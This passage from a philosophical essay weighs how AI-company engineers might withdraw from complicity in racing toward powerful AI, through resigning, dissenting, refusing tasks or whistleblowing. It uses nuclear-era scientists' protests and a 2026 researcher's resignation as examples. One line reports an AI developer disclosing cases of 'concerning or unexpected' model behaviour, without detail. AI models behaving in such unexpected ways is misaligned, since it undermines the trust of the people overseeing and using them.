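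Most developers also don't seem to count as remote. The abortion took place long before the parents had their child vaccinated, and vaccinating one more child doesn't make it worse. But engineers build the next frontier model, so their contribution comes before the wrong. A hospital that uses a finished model to read X-rays is more like the parents, though its fees help pay for the next model.

The Congregation was much stricter with researchers than with parents. It told them to refuse such cells even if they had no close connection with the abortion, because they should keep their research clear of a gravely unjust situation. It also said that, within an organisation, the people who decide to use the cells have a different responsibility from those with no voice in the decision. At an AI company, that distinction does more to excuse a caterer or a junior administrator than a training engineer,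 because she builds the system even if nobody consults her about what to build, and theologians would call that immediate cooperation or something close to it.

### Protest without results

In a 1979 essay, *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence*, Thomas Hill defended protests that achieve nothing. Suppose someone living under a murderous regime could denounce it but knows this won't save any of its victims. Hill thought the person may still have a good reason to speak, because speaking dissociates them from the people who commit the injustice. Staying silent can look like going along with it, and we care about whom we stand with as well as what we achieve.

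This is probably the best defence of signing a statement that no politician will read. It also explains why a person who did nothing wrong might still want to speak out, which the legal rules do not. A retired Google engineer who never worked on AI has no crime to withdraw from, but she may not want anyone to think she approves of what her old employer is doing.

Dissociation is harder for people who are still taking part. Suppose a man belongs to a club that refuses to admit Jews. He denounces the rule at every annual dinner but pays his subscription again each year. His speeches are better than nothing, and he may have a reason to stay if he is trying to get the rule changed, but he can't say that he has dissociated himself from the club. A developer who signs a statement against the race to superintelligence and then goes back to work has the same problem, and her work matters more to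 the company than his subscription does to the club.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

Exit and voice can strengthen each other, since managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to go to Microsoft. But exit can also weaken voice. If a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to private schools, and the school then loses the people most likely to make it improve. An AI company could lose its most worried researchers in the same way. Suppose that 30 of 100 senior researchers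 would oppose a dangerous launch. If 20 of them resign and the company replaces them with supporters of the launch, only 10 opponents remain.

Hirschman saw that people can't completely escape the effects of some organisations by leaving them. Parents who choose a private school still live among people who went to the bad school they avoided. Similarly, an AI researcher who resigns is no safer than her former colleagues if the company causes a catastrophe. Hirschman concluded that people in this position should resign in protest and say why, so that they continue the argument from outside.

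Hirschman was puzzled that hardly any senior officials had resigned publicly over the Vietnam War. One explanation was that Lyndon Johnson's government had given its doubters a recognised role as dissenters. They felt they had done their duty by objecting, and everyone else could predict and discount their objections. The doubters also told themselves they had to stay in case things got even worse. Hirschman noticed that this argument for staying grows stronger as the organisation becomes more dangerous, and he conceded uncomfortably that the world might need a few spineless people near the nuclear button in a real crisis.

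An AI company could easily treat its safety researchers like Johnson's doubters. If one of them says at every meeting that the next model might kill everyone, her colleagues may eventually stop listening. She would probably have more influence if her managers knew that she had savings, another job offer and a definite point at which she would quit.

### Scientists who signed, refused or left

Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project in 1939 by persuading Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They asked that even then he consider the moral responsibilities involved.

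Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, held it until August, and Truman apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. By the date on the petition, the signers had little left to stop, because the army had tested the first bomb the day before. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, they had supplied the weapon and couldn't get it back. Edward Teller, who refused to sign, had told Szilard that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls".

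Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, stopped work on the Manhattan Project and said nothing. He had joined because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave Los Alamos, and he left on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union and let him leave on the condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. The project continued without him, and no other scientist is known to have left it on moral grounds.

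In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why the others had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until afterwards. Some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan. Others worried about their careers. He thought most of them weren't troubled, and were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used. AI developers have given all of these reasons except the one about Japan.

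Rotblat's departure ended his own part in the bomb project but didn't otherwise change what happened in 1945. He achieved much more in the following decades. He moved into medical physics, helped show how dangerous the fallout from hydrogen bomb tests was, and in 1957 co-founded the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Szilard didn't leave before Hiroshima, but he too tried to repair the damage, first by campaigning successfully for civilian control of atomic energy.

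German scientists wrote the Mainau Declaration, which 18 Nobel laureates issued near Lake Constance in July 1955. It warned that nations would cease to exist if they didn't renounce force as a last resort. Within a year, 52 laureates had signed it. The signatories didn't promise to do anything themselves. No nation renounced force, and the Soviet Union tested a much more powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

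The Göttingen Declaration of April 1957 had a narrower aim, which was to keep nuclear weapons out of the West German army. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted tactical nuclear weapons for the army and had just described them as little more than a development of artillery. Eighteen leading nuclear scientists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, objected and declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons in any way. Adenauer was annoyed, but within days he invited some of them to talks. In 1958 the West German parliament still voted to equip the army to deliver nuclear weapons, with the warheads staying under American control.

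West Germany never built its own nuclear bomb. The 18 may have had little to do with that, because the country had already promised its allies in 1954 not to produce one. But a government that wanted to break this promise would have needed people like them, and the 18, unlike the 52 laureates of Mainau, had said in advance that they wouldn't help.

American academics used the same method against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that David Parnas had already refused to work on. By 1986 about 6,500 professors, researchers and graduate students, including more than half the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments, had pledged neither to seek nor to accept money from the programme. Officials replied that they had plenty of other applicants. Congress kept funding the programme but gave it much less than Reagan wanted, and the government ended it in 1993 without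 building the shield. The end of the Cold War and the technical problems probably contributed more to this than the pledge did. But the pledge made it hard for officials to claim that the country's best physicists believed in the project.

These scientists had an advantage over AI developers, since most of those who took the two pledges were refusing work they hadn't started. It is much easier to turn down a grant than to leave a career, and refusing before the work begins leaves no methods behind for others to use. A graduate student considering an offer from a frontier company in 2026 is in a similar position. Someone who has trained models there for five years is more like Rotblat in 1944, or like Szilard if she has waited until very late.

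### Jacob Coxon

Coxon spoke out when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon was leaving the industry, so he wasn't taking his skills to a rival. Coxon also suggested that governments might need to ban improvements in AI capabilities for a while.

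Leaving cost Coxon his Anthropic shares. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left two months before any of them would have vested, or become his to keep. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their shares. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he still held shares in OpenAI, where he had spent most of his three years in the industry.

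He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on. Mills calls him a "whistleblower", which is a little generous, because he was refusing to take part in something his employer did openly rather than exposing a hidden wrong.

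By legal standards, he did most of what an accomplice should do to withdraw. He stopped, told the others why, and tried to get the authorities to act. But he couldn't take back his research on training, which both companies can go on using.

It is too early to know what Coxon achieved by resigning. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development, but the blogger paddo points out in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Sanders was already drafting it. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself, though not by halting the training of new models. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Paddo concludes that this agreement required no sacrifice from Amodei and changed nothing. That may be too harsh, since a chief executive who admits the danger makes it easier for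 politicians to regulate his company, but Anthropic did carry on building AI. When PBS News interviewed Coxon on 17 September (*As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, 2026), OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models.

Paddo attributes the wide readership of Coxon's posts to Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and other senior staff, who confirmed what he said. Two earlier resignations carried much the same message to fewer people. Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million, while Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. If paddo is right, Coxon needed colleagues who stayed, though they also needed him, because they had held these beliefs for years without causing anything like this reaction.

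This is only one case, and good planning may account for some of the difference. Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, so he had planned the publicity. That is no reason to doubt his sincerity, since anyone who gives up a career to warn the public would sensibly try to reach them.

### Comparing the options

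Suppose an engineer at a frontier company trains more powerful models and has come to think she has no justification for doing so. The table compares seven things she could do. "Shared purpose" refers to Christopher Kutz's test of whether she still intends to do her part in what the company is doing.

| What she does | Ends her contribution? | Ends shared purpose? | Lowers the risk? | Informs others? | Repairs past work? |
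|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement | No | No | Only if governments or colleagues respond | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Dissents inside the company | No | Partly | Yes, if managers listen | Only colleagues | Rarely |
| Refuses certain tasks | Only to those tasks | Partly | A little, if she is hard to replace | Her managers and team | No |
| Moves to safety work | Mostly, if the work doesn't speed up the next model | Not necessarily | Perhaps a lot | Not by itself | Possibly |
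| Resigns quietly | Future work only | Yes | A little | Hardly | No |
| Resigns publicly | Future work only | Yes | More, if others respond | Yes | A little |
| Blows the whistle | Not unless she also leaves | For the wrong she reports | Perhaps a lot, if the danger is specific | Yes, with evidence | Sometimes |

Signing does worst on the first two questions, which supports premise 5. It does better on informing others, so it makes sense to combine it with something else.

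*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses the company's internal messages to describe a case in which dissent worked. But an engineer who objects to a project and then does her share of it anyway is still taking part. Becerra spoke up too, when he told Cooper that they should go. The engineer's objections may do more good than his did, because managers have time to think about them and she can keep repeating them.

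Refusing certain tasks is an underrated option. An engineer might decline to help a model improve its successor but continue to fix bugs in an existing product. She stops doing the work she thinks most dangerous and keeps her access to meetings. Her refusal is also a good test of whether her company tolerates dissent. But if a colleague immediately takes over the task, the refusal changes little, and she has to be honest about whether the product she maintains is funding the work she refused.

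An engineer who resigns quietly ends her complicity in future models more completely than one who moves to safety work, but she may do much less good. In the earlier examples, an engineer whom the company could easily replace prevented 2,000 deaths in expectation by leaving, while the safety researcher who stayed saved 50,000 lives on balance. An engineer who could do as much good as that researcher, and couldn't do it anywhere else, would have a strong reason to stay and change teams. She would then contribute less and have a justification for what she still contributed, but she wouldn't have withdrawn.

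Quiet resignation at least differs from what Formella did, because a company notices when an engineer stops coming to work, though it doesn't know why. If she tells human resources that she wants to spend more time with her family, her colleagues never hear her real reason and so can't reconsider in light of it. She could tell them the truth in a short email without attracting publicity or breaking any confidence.

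Whistleblowing is the only option designed to stop a particular danger, so it comes closest to undoing what a developer has already contributed. But a whistleblower needs something specific to report, which Coxon, by his own account, didn't have.

### What leavers still owe

Kutz and John Gardner would disagree about an engineer whose old company uses her training method in a model it builds a year after she leaves. On Kutz's view, she no longer takes part in the project, so she isn't accountable for the new model as a participant. On Gardner's view, she is still contributing to it through her former colleagues. I think each view is partly right. She does nothing new that is blameworthy, but the danger comes partly from her work, so she has more reason than a stranger to do something about it. She may owe this as a moral remainder even if her work was justified when she did it.

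What a developer can do to stop being complicit depends on how she contributed. An engineer who published a training method can explain its dangers, decline to help anyone improve it and work on ways to detect or control models trained with it. One who recruited 20 people can write to them. Someone who spent years telling journalists that her company was the responsible one should, if she no longer believes it, correct the record as prominently as she made the claim. She should keep genuine trade secrets, but a duty of confidentiality doesn't stop her from saying what she thinks of the company's plans.

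Shares are a harder problem because a former employee who keeps them profits if the company wins the race. She also has a motive to keep quiet or support weaker regulation, which is why Coxon's remark about having nothing to gain was persuasive about Anthropic and less so about OpenAI. Merely benefiting from a wrong isn't complicity, but it is hard to see why anyone should keep the profits of work they now think wrongfully endangered everyone.

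If she already owns the shares, selling them and donating the money seems a better way to avoid this than forfeiting them. Forfeiting $2 million in shares would make the other shareholders slightly richer, while donating that amount could pay ten safety researchers $200,000 each for a year. Selling also leaves her with no stake in the company.

If we only count expected deaths, whether Coxon should have stayed another two months and donated his Anthropic shares depends on how replaceable he was, as with MacAskill's petrochemical engineer. Suppose the shares had been worth $2 million. Good charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so the donation might have saved 400 people. In the example of the 2,000 people, two months of one engineer's work on a two-year project would cause about 3,300 deaths in expectation if nobody could replace him, and about 170 if a substitute could immediately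 do 95% of his work. But this calculation leaves out how much more seriously people take a warning from someone who has just given up a fortune, and the same reasoning could lead a person to keep postponing their resignation.

What people owe after they withdraw should be in proportion to what they contributed, as it is in the law. Rotblat devoted much of the 60 years after he left the Manhattan Project to nuclear disarmament, and it would be absurd to demand that of a 27-year-old who spent three years as one researcher among thousands. The founder of a frontier company who came to think that building it had been a terrible mistake would have to do more than leave.

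### Is leaving just a way to keep one's hands clean?

Colleagues who stay sometimes suspect that people who leave care more about their own consciences than about the danger. If the company will build the same model anyway, leaving lets a person feel innocent without making anyone else safer, and whoever takes over the work may be less careful.

The complaint that someone who quits is being precious about her conscience would be fair if she were a safety researcher who was making a difference and left because she was embarrassed to say where she worked. It is much less convincing against a capabilities engineer, because it assumes that she would do good by staying, and most capabilities staff can't show that they would. Nobody makes this complaint about a burglar who gives up burglary, even if the gang quickly replaces him.

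Bernard Williams argued in a 1976 essay that the charge of moral self-indulgence applies to people who focus on their own virtue when they should focus on what they are doing and whom it affects. Someone can refuse to do a thing because it is cruel, without thinking about their own virtue at all. So we can't tell from a resignation alone whether it was self-indulgent. The charge doesn't apply to an engineer who left because she didn't want to endanger her neighbours, since her concern was for them.

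Her later choices may be better evidence. Suppose a government institute asks her, a year after she resigns, to spend six months testing her old company's newest model. She knows its weak points better than anyone outside the company. The work would be tedious, and she would have to deal with resentful former colleagues. If she refuses because she thinks the tests are a sham that would only help the company sell the model, she may well be right. But if she refuses because she promised herself never to touch a frontier model again, the colleagues who accused her of caring mainly about her own conscience have a point.
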